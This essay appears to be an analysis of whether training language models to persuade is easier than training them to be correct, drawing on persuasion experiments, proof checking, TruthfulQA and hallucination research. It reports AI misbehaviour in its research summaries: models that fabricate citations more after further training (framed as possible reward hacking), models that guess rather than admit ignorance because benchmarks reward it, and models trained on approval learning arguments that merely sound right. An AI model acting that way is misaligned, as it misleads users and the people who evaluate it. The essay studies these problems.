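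The researchers asked five general-purpose models to pick the more popular tweet in each pair. The models were right between 45.5% and 57.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. The researchers then fine-tuned the smallest model, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, on about three million tweets and their like counts, and its accuracy rose from 46.1% to 78.8%. Models can therefore learn much of what makes one plausible tweet more popular than another, but they had learned little of this from their general training. Human experts may not know much more, since the researchers found no significant correlation at a large company between how much marketers spent on each of more than 1,000 advertisements and how well it performed.

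The models did better at writing than at predicting. The researchers judged their tweets with another model, trained on likes from the whole dataset. By its ratings, GPT-4o would beat the original Vicuna about nine times in ten at improving an unpopular tweet, and the fine-tuned Vicuna would beat GPT-4o about 58% of the time. A model can write well without judging well, since almost any competent rewrite improves a dull tweet, while choosing between two good ones depends on small differences. But the judge only predicts likes, and no real audience saw the rewrites in this contest. The paper also doesn't settle how models compare with professionals, because it gives GPT-4o's loss rate against the best human marketer as 36% in one place and 64% in another.

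The forecast number of likes fell when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrote tweets that were already popular. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, found something similar with paraphrasing. They collected short texts that already sounded persuasive, from clickbait to election debates, and had models rewrite them to sound more or less persuasive. Three people compared the texts in each of 2,697 pairs. The researchers used these judgements to train a scoring program with a scale from −3 to 3, then used it on 200 new texts.

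When the prompt described the model as a helpful assistant and asked only for a paraphrase, all five models tested made the texts sound less persuasive on average. Human judges confirmed this for Llama 3, preferring the originals by an average of 1.13 points. All the models could make text sound more persuasive on request. Llama 3 tended to do so even when asked only for a paraphrase if the prompt described it as a tabloid journalist.

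So by default, models seem to make striking text more like ordinary, competent prose. This supports the view that persuasive writing has something that plausible writing lacks. But part of the effect is expected, because anyone who rewrites unusually persuasive texts or unusually popular tweets will tend to produce something more typical. Pauli and colleagues also measured only how persuasive the language sounds, and state that they did not test whether it persuades people.

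### Likes, ratings and money

Likes and ratings are easy to collect, but neither shows that anyone changed their mind. Most people who follow an environmental group such as Greenpeace already care about the climate, and a tweet may get more likes because the platform showed it to more people. Singh and colleagues reply that models ranked similarly on other tasks, including one based on how people's opinions changed after reading arguments. The rank correlation was 0.69, which suggests that likes are related to persuasion, though most of the other tasks also measured attention or approval.

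In two experiments with 658 and 642 people, reported in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had each participant read short appeals for six cancer charities, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5. Participants marked each appeal as liked, disliked or neutral and rated its persuasiveness, and they could keep a ten-cent bonus or give it away. Donations correlated with likes at only 0.26 and 0.31 in the two experiments, and with ratings at 0.34 and 0.38. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, an analysis of 40 earlier results, reports a similar correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes. The paper treats this correlation as support for using ratings when preparing a campaign.

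Even a high correlation wouldn't show that the higher-rated message persuades more, because these figures compare people, not messages. Suppose leaflets A and B each go to one easily moved reader and one sceptic. A's readers rate it 9 and 3 out of ten, and move by 7 points and 1 point. B's readers rate it 8 and 2, and move by 8 points and 2 points. Across the four readers, the correlation between rating and movement is about 0.95. But A has the higher average rating, 6 against 5, while B moves people further on average, by 5 points against 4, so a campaign that relied on ratings would print the less persuasive leaflet.

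In their second experiment, Caffier and colleagues found that tailoring appeals affected donations and ratings differently. Appeals tailored to the reader received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for appeals tailored to a different sort of person. The corresponding ratings for GPT-4.5's appeals were 4.93, 4.94 and 4.55 out of seven. Tailoring to the reader thus increased donations without improving ratings, and tailoring to the wrong sort of person lowered ratings with almost no effect on donations. In the first experiment, ratings and donations agreed. In both experiments, GPT-4.5's appeals received more likes, higher ratings and more money than the human ones.

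Ratings can therefore detect large differences between groups of messages, but they are risky for choosing between similar ones. They may also overstate how persuasive a message is. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that people may rate a message highly because a high rating seems like the right answer, or because the question is hypothetical.

### Where persuading is harder

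Persuading could be harder than sounding plausible in four ways: the training signal could be harder to get, the model could need more optimisation, the task could require more knowledge or reasoning, or models could lag further behind skilled people. The evidence best supports the first. Ordinary text shows what competent writers wrote, but rarely which readers changed their minds. Companies have millions of likes, and a small model learned a good deal from likes about which tweets do well. To train for changed opinions, a developer would have to survey readers, which costs much more.

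How much training a model needs to be persuasive depends on the standard. The better open models needed only 10,000 general training examples on top of pretraining to write political messages about as persuasive as human ones. In a pilot with 2,325 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between a Llama 2 model they had fine-tuned this way and Meta's own chat version. Picking the better of two good tweets took far more specialised training. The political experiment doesn't show how much training a model would need to write the most effective messages consistently, because the researchers did not train any model to be persuasive.

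For short political messages, persuading does not seem to require much more knowledge or reasoning than sounding plausible, since a model with 7 billion parameters persuaded about as well as the largest. The better models were also no less persuasive than people.

These findings cover only the effect of one short text, measured soon afterwards. In a conversation the reader can object and the model has to answer, which leaves more room for skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models have since beaten expert human persuaders in written conversation. But the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that model size was not the main driver of persuasion in conversation either. Persuading someone who keeps arguing back, or who will hear a good reply from the other side tomorrow,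 may be much harder than sounding plausible, but experiments with a single 200-word message can't show whether it is.

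## Whether persuading is easier than being right

After reading an explanation of why prices rise, anyone can say whether it convinced them. To say whether it was correct, they would need to know some economics. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes argues from this difference that it is easier to train a model to persuade people than to explain things correctly:

1. Training needs a judgement on each of a very large number of attempts.
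2. Anyone can report whether an attempt persuaded them, so judgements of persuasion are cheap.
3. They also come quickly, since a conversation takes minutes and people can answer as soon as it ends.
4. Only an expert can judge whether an explanation is correct, and experts are slower and cost more.
5. Fairly standard tactics persuade most people, and a model can easily imitate them.
6. So the same effort will do more for a model's persuasiveness than for its correctness.

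Most of this is about the training signal, but the claim about tactics is about how much knowledge and reasoning persuasion takes. Barnes guesses that rhetorical flourish, a show of empathy and pretending to belong to the listener's own group matter more than careful, consistent argument. Barnes also points out that even very weak chatbots such as ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, gave people the illusion of talking to somebody.

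The experiment with single messages from 24 models supports half of this guess, since a fairly small model persuaded about as well as the largest. But emotional and moral language didn't explain why some models were more persuasive than others, and the experiment didn't test faked empathy or group membership.

### What $100 million buys

Barnes also estimates how cheap the signal is. A developer with $100 million could pay people $20 an hour to talk to a model and then report their opinions. That would buy 5 million hours, or 30 million ten-minute conversations.

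Now suppose the developer spends the same budget on correctness. If an expert charges $100 an hour and takes an hour to check one explanation, the budget covers one million checks. The gap is thirtyfold because the expert's hourly pay is five times higher and each check takes six times as long. The gap would shrink to fivefold if a check took ten minutes, and grow to 240-fold if it took an eight-hour day.

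However, an expert can often settle in a single reading whether an explanation is correct, while one listener's change of opinion is almost no evidence that the explanation is persuasive, because people's answers shift for many reasons. If changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier example of the bridge leaflet, it takes about 126 people to detect a five-point effect reliably and more than 3,100 to detect a one-point effect. At $3.33 a conversation, detecting the larger effect costs about $420 and detecting the smaller one costs over $10,000, compared with the expert's fee of $100.

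This comparison somewhat overstates how hard it is to train for persuasion, because training doesn't have to test one draft at a time. The same 30 million conversations can show whether examples help and whether short replies beat long ones, among other things. A developer could also ask people whether the model persuaded them, instead of measuring whether their views changed. That needs no control group, but it measures perceived persuasiveness, and such ratings can favour the less persuasive of two texts. So the thirtyfold advantage applies mainly to seeming convincing, and it is harder to train a model to change minds.

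Companies can measure behaviour directly with A/B tests, showing two versions of an advertisement to different people at random to see which sells more. Barnes lists these tests as another easy source of training data. In the comments on the essay, one reader said that direct marketers had long used them to find arguments that reliably sell. Another replied that the most favourable large study they knew of, covering 2.2 billion Google advertisements, had found only small effects. Because small effects take huge samples to detect, almost no one except an advertising platform could easily collect this kind of data.

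### Whether the belief lasts

Barnes admits that asking people what they think straight after a conversation is an imperfect signal. It captures only the short term, and people's stated beliefs may differ from their actual ones.

Follow-up surveys would help, and they needn't cost much. If participants get a five-minute survey a month later and 60% answer it, each usable result costs about $7.20, and $100 million still buys nearly 14 million of them. The delay is a bigger problem than the money, because reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds that each build on the one before, and 100 rounds with a month's wait after each would take more than eight years. A developer would probably collect one large batch of results instead, train a reward model on it to predict what people will think a month later, and optimise the language model's replies against those predictions. This is much faster,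 but it brings back the risk of over-optimisation, where the predicted score rises but the real effect doesn't.

Barnes answers part of this objection well. A model can keep someone persuaded even if no single conversation has a lasting effect, provided the person comes to trust it above other sources and returns before the effect wears off. A company can see whether users return without asking them anything. But people check a weather app every morning without it changing their opinions, so frequent visits are only weak evidence of persuasion.

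### Philosophy, where nobody can mark the answers

A commenter on *Risks from AI persuasion* argued that the gap between persuading and being correct is widest in philosophy, where hiring experts doesn't solve the problem. Labellers can easily say whether an argument about free will persuaded them, as they can on any other subject, but we have little idea what makes a philosophical explanation correct. A developer with enough money can hire economists to check explanations of inflation, but however many philosophers it hired, equally able ones would often give opposite opinions.

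The commenter considered this a central problem for defending people against persuasion by AI. Dai agrees in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, and says that such a defence may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it can reach answers. Judging by the pace of comparable fields, Dai thinks this could take at least several decades.

One small part of philosophy does allow checking. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, an April 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends using AI to look for proofs that start from reasonable principles and reach a controversial conclusion. In 1970, for instance, Amartya Sen proved that no society can satisfy both a minimal form of liberalism and the rule that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, society should too. Readers of such a proof must give up a principle or accept the conclusion,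 but the proof doesn't establish which they should do.

The writer asked Claude for three new proofs of this kind and found one somewhat interesting but obvious and the other two uninteresting. One of the uninteresting proofs was a special case of Sen's. A commenter noticed that the first proof never used one of its assumptions. So even here, checking the logic misses much of what matters, because a valid proof may teach readers nothing.

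In a follow-up later in 2026, the same writer turned to questions that proofs can't settle. The writer argues that trying to improve a model's philosophy by having professional philosophers grade its arguments would train it to produce arguments that sound right to philosophers, whether or not they are right. Even a well-meaning AI system might then talk people into a badly mistaken ethical theory, with nobody able to show where the mistake lay.

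The objection is strong, though it doesn't make philosophers' grades worthless. Philosophers are good at spotting invalid steps and words that change meaning halfway through an argument, so their grades would train a model to avoid many bad arguments. The remaining mistakes would be ones the graders also tend to make, and more grading by the same people wouldn't remove them.

The writer suggests, as a possible remedy, training on human feedback but reversing the reward whenever people approve of something provably wrong. If graders praised a slick but faulty solution to a probability puzzle, this scheme would penalise the model, whereas ordinary training would reward it. In moral philosophy nobody can prove the graders wrong, so the scheme helps there only if the model applies what it learned from such puzzles.

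The writer says that the scheme probably wouldn't work and might even increase the risk. A model could learn to recognise the checkable questions and be careful only with those. The training data is also a concern, because a large collection of wrong answers that fooled people is what somebody would need to train a model to fool them.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is more hopeful, and puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. People already know things that they can't verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution never selected our ancestors for philosophical ability, which seems to have come with a general ability to reason, and AI might gain it the same way.

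One of the post's proposals relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Philosophers would grade AI systems until the systems somewhat surpassed them, then those systems would grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would assess the quality of the reasoning, whatever its conclusion. But because the process starts with philosophers' grades, a weakness that all the graders share could pass from each generation to the next. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

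Carl Shulman, whose ideas Barnes's essay also draws on heavily, has proposed a method that makes better use of easy checks. Developers would train several AI systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and forecasting, and then put the philosophical questions to whichever did best. This avoids rewarding systems for arguments that please philosophers. It assumes that methods that work in checkable subjects also work in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that they may not, since sound reasoning from mistaken moral intuitions can still lead to mistaken conclusions.

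*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* treats philosophy as the same kind of problem as getting other good conceptual research from AI systems, but allows that ethics may be especially hard to evaluate. That seems right in that some arguments are harder to evaluate than others. A grader can fairly easily mark down an argument for an invalid step, but may be unable to grade one whose steps are valid and whose starting point is disputed.

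### Mathematics and code, where a computer can

Mathematics used to be a good example of how much effort it takes to check experts' work. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 wrong proofs in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, and several mathematicians checked it for two months before a question from one of them exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair.

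A proof assistant is a program that can do this checking. The mathematician writes every step in a formal language, such as Lean, and the program confirms that each one follows from the steps before. The hard part is writing the steps, because mathematicians usually skip whatever seems obvious and rely on centuries of earlier work. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) quotes a 2005 estimate that translating one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a week of work.

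AI has made translating proofs into Lean much faster. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof about the equations that describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 more to translate it into Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

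Cook assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long to translate as a page of a textbook. At 40 hours for a textbook page, the 166-page proof would have taken people 132,800 hours. Cook compares this with the 17 hours and describes the drop in cost as four orders of magnitude. But the 17 hours are elapsed time and don't account for the cost of computing. A reader commenting on the article estimated that cost at $1 million or $2 million, which would make the translation only about ten times cheaper than human labour.

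That same autumn, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the 13-million-line proof in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been leading a multi-year project to do the same, compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool on it. Buzzard told Anthropic that these techniques will make it possible to rigorously check mathematics written by language models, which has usually been extremely laborious for people.

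For training, the effort of translating human papers into Lean matters less than the effort of checking each attempt. If a model writes its attempts in Lean from the start, the program can check each one without an expert, and the results have none of the noise in people's reports of their opinions. Barnes's argument is therefore reversed in formal mathematics, where correctness is easier to measure than persuasiveness and gives a better training signal. The mathematics can still be hard, and because a checker can only reward successes, a model that never proves anything learns nothing from it.

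Code is similar, since unit tests already give an easy but partial check, and a proof can cover every case. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean and proved that the new version works correctly for every possible input. *AI for AI for epistemics* says that AI systems have become so good at programming partly because evidence of what works is easy to get.

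A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement someone wrote down, but a person still has to make sure it was the right statement. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the theorem fits on one line and a program could compare Claude's version with the one in Lean's main library. It would be much harder for a bank that wants to prove its software secure, since the bank would first have to define "secure" completely and precisely.

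The other limit is that much mathematics is still written in ordinary prose. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 problems, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours. That is a low rate, but a day is a short time to read so many papers, and other errors may not have been found yet.

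Low prices for successful proofs can also mislead. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that OpenAI spent under $2,000 on each of ten long-standing problems that its model solved, but did not reveal how many others it had spent $2,000 on without success. When a reliable checker catches failed proofs, they only waste computing time, but a failed attempt at philosophy may look just like a successful one.

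### When being right is what persuades

Persuasion and correctness overlap in practice because true evidence can persuade people, although the comparison so far has treated them as competing for the same $100 million. The mathematicians who gained confidence in the Navier–Stokes proof were persuaded by a program's verification of it, and charm would have done little to help. If a developer trained a model to persuade listeners who check everything, being right would often be the easiest way for it to succeed.

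Barnes describes a less reassuring version of this. An AI assistant gives its user correct and relevant information on everyday matters the user can check, such as train times and recipes. The user comes to trust it more than friends, and then also believes it on questions that are impossible to check, say, about foreign policy. Persuading in this way isn't easier than being right, because it depends on having been right many times before, but the resulting trust can extend to claims that don't deserve it.

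In *Language models are persuasive*, a commentary on two large experiments with political conversations, Stafford calls the persuasiveness of language models a good thing. That is easier to accept when people change their minds because of sound evidence, and experiments can measure how much of an advantage the truth has in an argument.

### Sorting subjects by the cost of checking

Persuading is easier to train for than being right in some subjects and harder in others, depending mostly on the cost of checking an answer. The costs of checking given below are rough estimates. For comparison, one person's report after a conversation costs $3.33, and reliably measuring a five-point change of opinion costs about $420.

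| Subject | What settles whether an answer is right | Cost of one check | Which is easier to train for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs written in Lean | A program | Very little, usually within minutes | Being right |
| Software with good tests | A program | Very little, usually within minutes | Being right, in the cases tested |
| Forecasts for next month | The event | Very little, after a month | Being right, if the developer can wait |
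| Explanations of textbook economics | An expert | About $100 | Seeming convincing, though not clearly changing minds |
| Lifelong effects of a diet | Long studies of many people | Millions of dollars, over decades | Persuading |
| Moral philosophy | Nothing that everyone accepts | No amount is enough | Persuading |

Developers don't have to wait a month to check forecasts, because they can use past events that happened after the model's training data ended. Economics could move up the table if experts worked faster, perhaps with AI tools that find the relevant evidence. *AI for AI for epistemics* places conceptual clarification among the hard cases, because it is difficult to tell text that makes an idea clearer from text that is merely satisfying to read.

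A single answer can also span several rows. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to fix the interest rate on a mortgage for five years. Code can check the monthly payments immediately, but the forecast of interest rates can only be checked as the five years pass, and there is no agreed answer to how much the borrower should pay for peace of mind. Training with easy checks will make the payment calculations reliable long before the rest, and a borrower who finds that they are correct may well trust the whole reply.

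## What learning to predict text selects

During pretraining, the next-word loss only compares a model's predictions with what somebody wrote, so it rewards plausibility almost directly, because most documents look like the work of a competent writer. It rewards accuracy only where the true statement is also the likelier continuation. That is true of many facts, such as the capital of France, which documents name often and rarely get wrong, but not of facts that people commonly get wrong or hardly ever write down.

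### When a misconception outnumbers its correction

Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, which it doesn't. Suppose that 100 documents discuss the habit, and that 70 of them say it leads to arthritis while 30 say it does no harm. As with Canberra and Sydney, a model does best by matching these proportions, which gives an average loss of

0.7 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.3) = 0.61

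A model that gives the correct ending a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 2.11, more than three times as high. Training would lower the correct ending's probability until the model gave arthritis, the incorrect ending, a probability of 0.7.

Always choosing the model's most likely ending can make the problem worse, because a 70% majority for arthritis in the training text becomes 100% of the answers.

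However, the loss also rewards learning which sources tend to be right. Suppose that 20 of the documents are medical pages, of which 18 are correct, and 80 are forum posts, of which 12 are correct. A model that can tell them apart gives the correct ending a probability of 0.9 on medical pages and 0.15 on forums, which lowers its average loss to 0.40. This model has learned what doctors say about knuckles, but whether it gives a user that answer depends on which kind of document the prompt resembles.

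### TruthfulQA

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested real models on misconceptions like this one. Their benchmark has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. They wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and dropped those it reliably got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without trying them on the model first. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes.

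The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access scored 94%. With the ordinary prompt, the smallest GPT-3 scored 37% and the largest 20%. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model began by explaining what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

Part of this fall came from small models giving more uninformative answers. The share of informative answers rose from 73% in the smallest GPT-3 to 98% in the largest. The share that were both true and informative rose only slightly, from 14% to 18%, so most of the increase in informative answers was in false ones.

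The researchers' choice of questions could also have made the largest GPT-3 look worse than it was. But its average score was also lower than the smallest model's on the 380 untested questions. In GPT-Neo/J, a model family that played no part in the selection, truthfulness fell from 44% to 27% as size increased. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. This fits the idea that they did worse on the original questions because they had learned popular beliefs more thoroughly.

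This trend reversed in some newer models. Lin and colleagues later added scores for several, including InstructGPT and Gopher, a Google DeepMind model whose developers had filtered its training text more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources. At the largest sizes, truthfulness increased with size again, though slowly. An Anthropic model showed the same reversal after it was trained to behave as if every conversation began with a request for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, it became less truthful with size, as GPT-3 had.

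The finding that larger models are less truthful therefore describes models from about 2021 that had learned only to imitate web text. Researchers still use the benchmark. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses its multiple-choice form because a program can easily score the answers. But the questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a recent model with a high score may have been trained on them.

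### Why models make up facts

Language models also make errors that don't come from popular misconceptions, such as inventing a birthday for someone obscure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that pretraining would produce such errors even if the training text contained no falsehoods, and that the usual ways of scoring models then help the errors survive.

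The first part of the argument compares writing valid statements with recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can take this quiz if we count a statement as marked "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The researchers prove that

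error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible errors) − miscalibration

Miscalibration here is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the text.

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model marks every date on the quiz invalid. The true date makes up half the quiz, so the model's error rate there is 50%. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%, when the model writes a date. A date picked at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

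A model could avoid all these errors by always writing "I don't know". But people rarely write that in documents, so such a model would be badly miscalibrated, and pretraining reduces miscalibration. This is why the researchers say that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining.

To estimate how many facts are missing from the text, they count the facts that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

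This rule doesn't explain every kind of invention. Invented references are among the best-known errors of language models, even though books and articles are usually mentioned several times, on publishers' pages and in other people's references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, suggests that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

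### Guessing against admitting ignorance

Later training reduces these errors, but developers choose between models partly by their benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Only one of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" scores 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for guessing is p − L × (1 − p), which is above zero only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). With no penalty, the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right, but with a penalty of 3 points, it should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

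| Chance of being right | "I don't know" | Guess, no penalty | Guess, wrong answers cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.3 | −1.8 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested how much this matters, using 4,326 factual questions and four leading models of late 2025. They had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This cut errors in every model but also lowered the share of correct answers, which fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. But when each error lost a point, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

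They also told the models the scoring rule in advance. The models then abstained more when the penalty for errors was larger, but not nearly enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, and without the double-checking, all four would have scored higher by refusing every question.

### Objections

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, attribute false answers to the transformer, the design behind most language models. They argue that a transformer has to produce a next word and has no internal record of what it knows, so no reward can teach it when not to answer. In their experiments, an external program checked the model's claims against a structured database and blocked any it couldn't confirm, which prevented all false answers.

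Those experiments show that an outside check can be enough, but they don't show that it is necessary. A model can also learn when to write "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for this answer significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

Another objection is that abstaining leaves the underlying problem in place. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) agrees that abstaining helps, but points out that the task still fails because the model's picture of the world is incomplete. If someone needs a birthday for a form, "I don't know" is more helpful than a wrong date because they know to look elsewhere, but less helpful than a web search that finds the right one.

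Models also make mistakes about things they know. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who lives 50 metres from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. The researchers wrote 500 everyday questions with similar traps, and the error rates of four leading models ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. In a second test, models often chose the wrong one of two similar scientists, even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

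Hu and colleagues attribute this to how often ideas occur together in the training text. Short distances appear with walking far more often than car washes appear with the need to bring a car, so the model follows the more common association. Their proof assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't help the model choose between the two associations, which is close to assuming that the model will answer wrongly. But the experiments don't depend on the proof, and they show that counting rare facts leaves out an important kind of error.

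Finally, the theory has a narrow notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, a fact is a statement that belongs to the kind of documents the model learns from. If those documents say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, that counts as a fact. The newer proof assumes that the training text has no errors, so misconceptions the model copies from its training text add to the errors the proof predicts.

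### How often leading models guess in late 2026

The company Artificial Analysis measures how often models answer wrongly when they could have admitted ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of its test, asks 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. It defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

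The hallucination rate excludes correct answers. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, 20 wrong and 5 partly right, and declines 15, its hallucination rate is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%, although it gets only 20% of all the questions wrong.

When Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 4% of the time. This was the lowest rate, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% in its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in its November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

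A model that refused every question would be useless but have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate doesn't measure knowledge. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. These scores and the models' hallucination rates imply that Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, while Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus's extra right answers could reflect more knowledge or more lucky guesses, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

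Calling these errors "guesses" is also partly an interpretation. The test counts wrong answers, some of which may be misconceptions that the model gives a high probability, and it marks lucky guesses as correct.

Rates were much higher a year earlier. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reported 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4, each with 39% of answers correct. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4% between two generations of Google's models. Such large differences between leading models would be hard to explain if hallucination were an unavoidable result of the transformer's design.

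Some of the scoring has changed as well. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test now makes up 10% of the company's main index and avoiding hallucinations another 5%. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and declines to answer the rest, one more guess raises its index score on average only if the guess has better than about a 56% chance of being right, whereas any chance would be enough if only accuracy counted.

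### What prediction teaches about persuasion

The training text contains many attempts to persuade, such as court speeches, fundraising letters and forum arguments. To predict this text well, a model has to learn how people argue. For example, if a letter to a council opens by praising its work on parks, a request about the parks probably follows. A model can learn to imitate persuasion without being rewarded for persuading anyone.

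Text also records some of the audience's reactions. Suppose a forum post argues for a four-day working week, and the first reply begins with either "Good point" or "Nonsense". To predict which, a model needs some idea of how people on that forum will react to the argument. Sometimes the reaction comes first, as when a newspaper reports that a letter saved the local library and then prints the letter. The model can then learn what successful letters look like.

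But this record is patchy, because most readers never reply, and those who change their minds a month later rarely go back to say so. This is consistent with the study by Singh and colleagues, in which general-purpose models did little better than chance at picking the more popular of two similar tweets. Imitation also favours typical writing over the best writing. If a prompt asks for a fundraising letter, the most likely continuation is an ordinary one, because most fundraising letters are ordinary.

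Ordinary text can still persuade people. The better open models in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues were as persuasive as human writers, although they were trained only with the next-word loss, which doesn't reward changing anyone's mind. This is good evidence that a model can learn to write persuasively on request from imitation alone.

This doesn't mean the model will try to persuade people when nobody asks. A pretrained model follows the text it is given rather than favouring one side, so it will continue a party leaflet in favour of the party and a debate transcript with speeches for both sides. Even after further training, the models that Pauli and colleagues tested made texts sound less persuasive by default when paraphrasing them, although all of them could make texts sound more persuasive on request.

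The same gap between ability and use appears with truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, the largest GPT-3 was truthful 58% of the time with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, 20% with the ordinary prompt and 12.5% with one that discouraged it, though its parameters were the same each time. Much of the gain came from non-committal answers rather than from knowledge, since only 21% of answers were both true and informative even with the best prompt.

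In a more recent comparison, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models at different stages of training. The rate of citation fabrication was 4.8% in models that had only been pretrained and 56.7% in those trained further. Asking for citations made the further-trained models fabricate far more. The three original pretrained models fabricated less when asked, but a fourth, added later, fabricated more. Asking for a longer answer didn't have the same effect.

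Pretraining text contains millions of references, so the pretrained models had probably learned what a believable one looks like. Their low rate of fabrication is therefore weak evidence that they couldn't fabricate one. The experiment covers only citations, and persuasion may behave differently, but it shows that a model's default behavior can be a poor guide to what it has learned. Naboulsi does not settle why models fabricate more after further training. That training may have rewarded answers that look well sourced, or it may have taught models to do as users ask, so that a model with no real citation invents one.

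## What training on human approval selects

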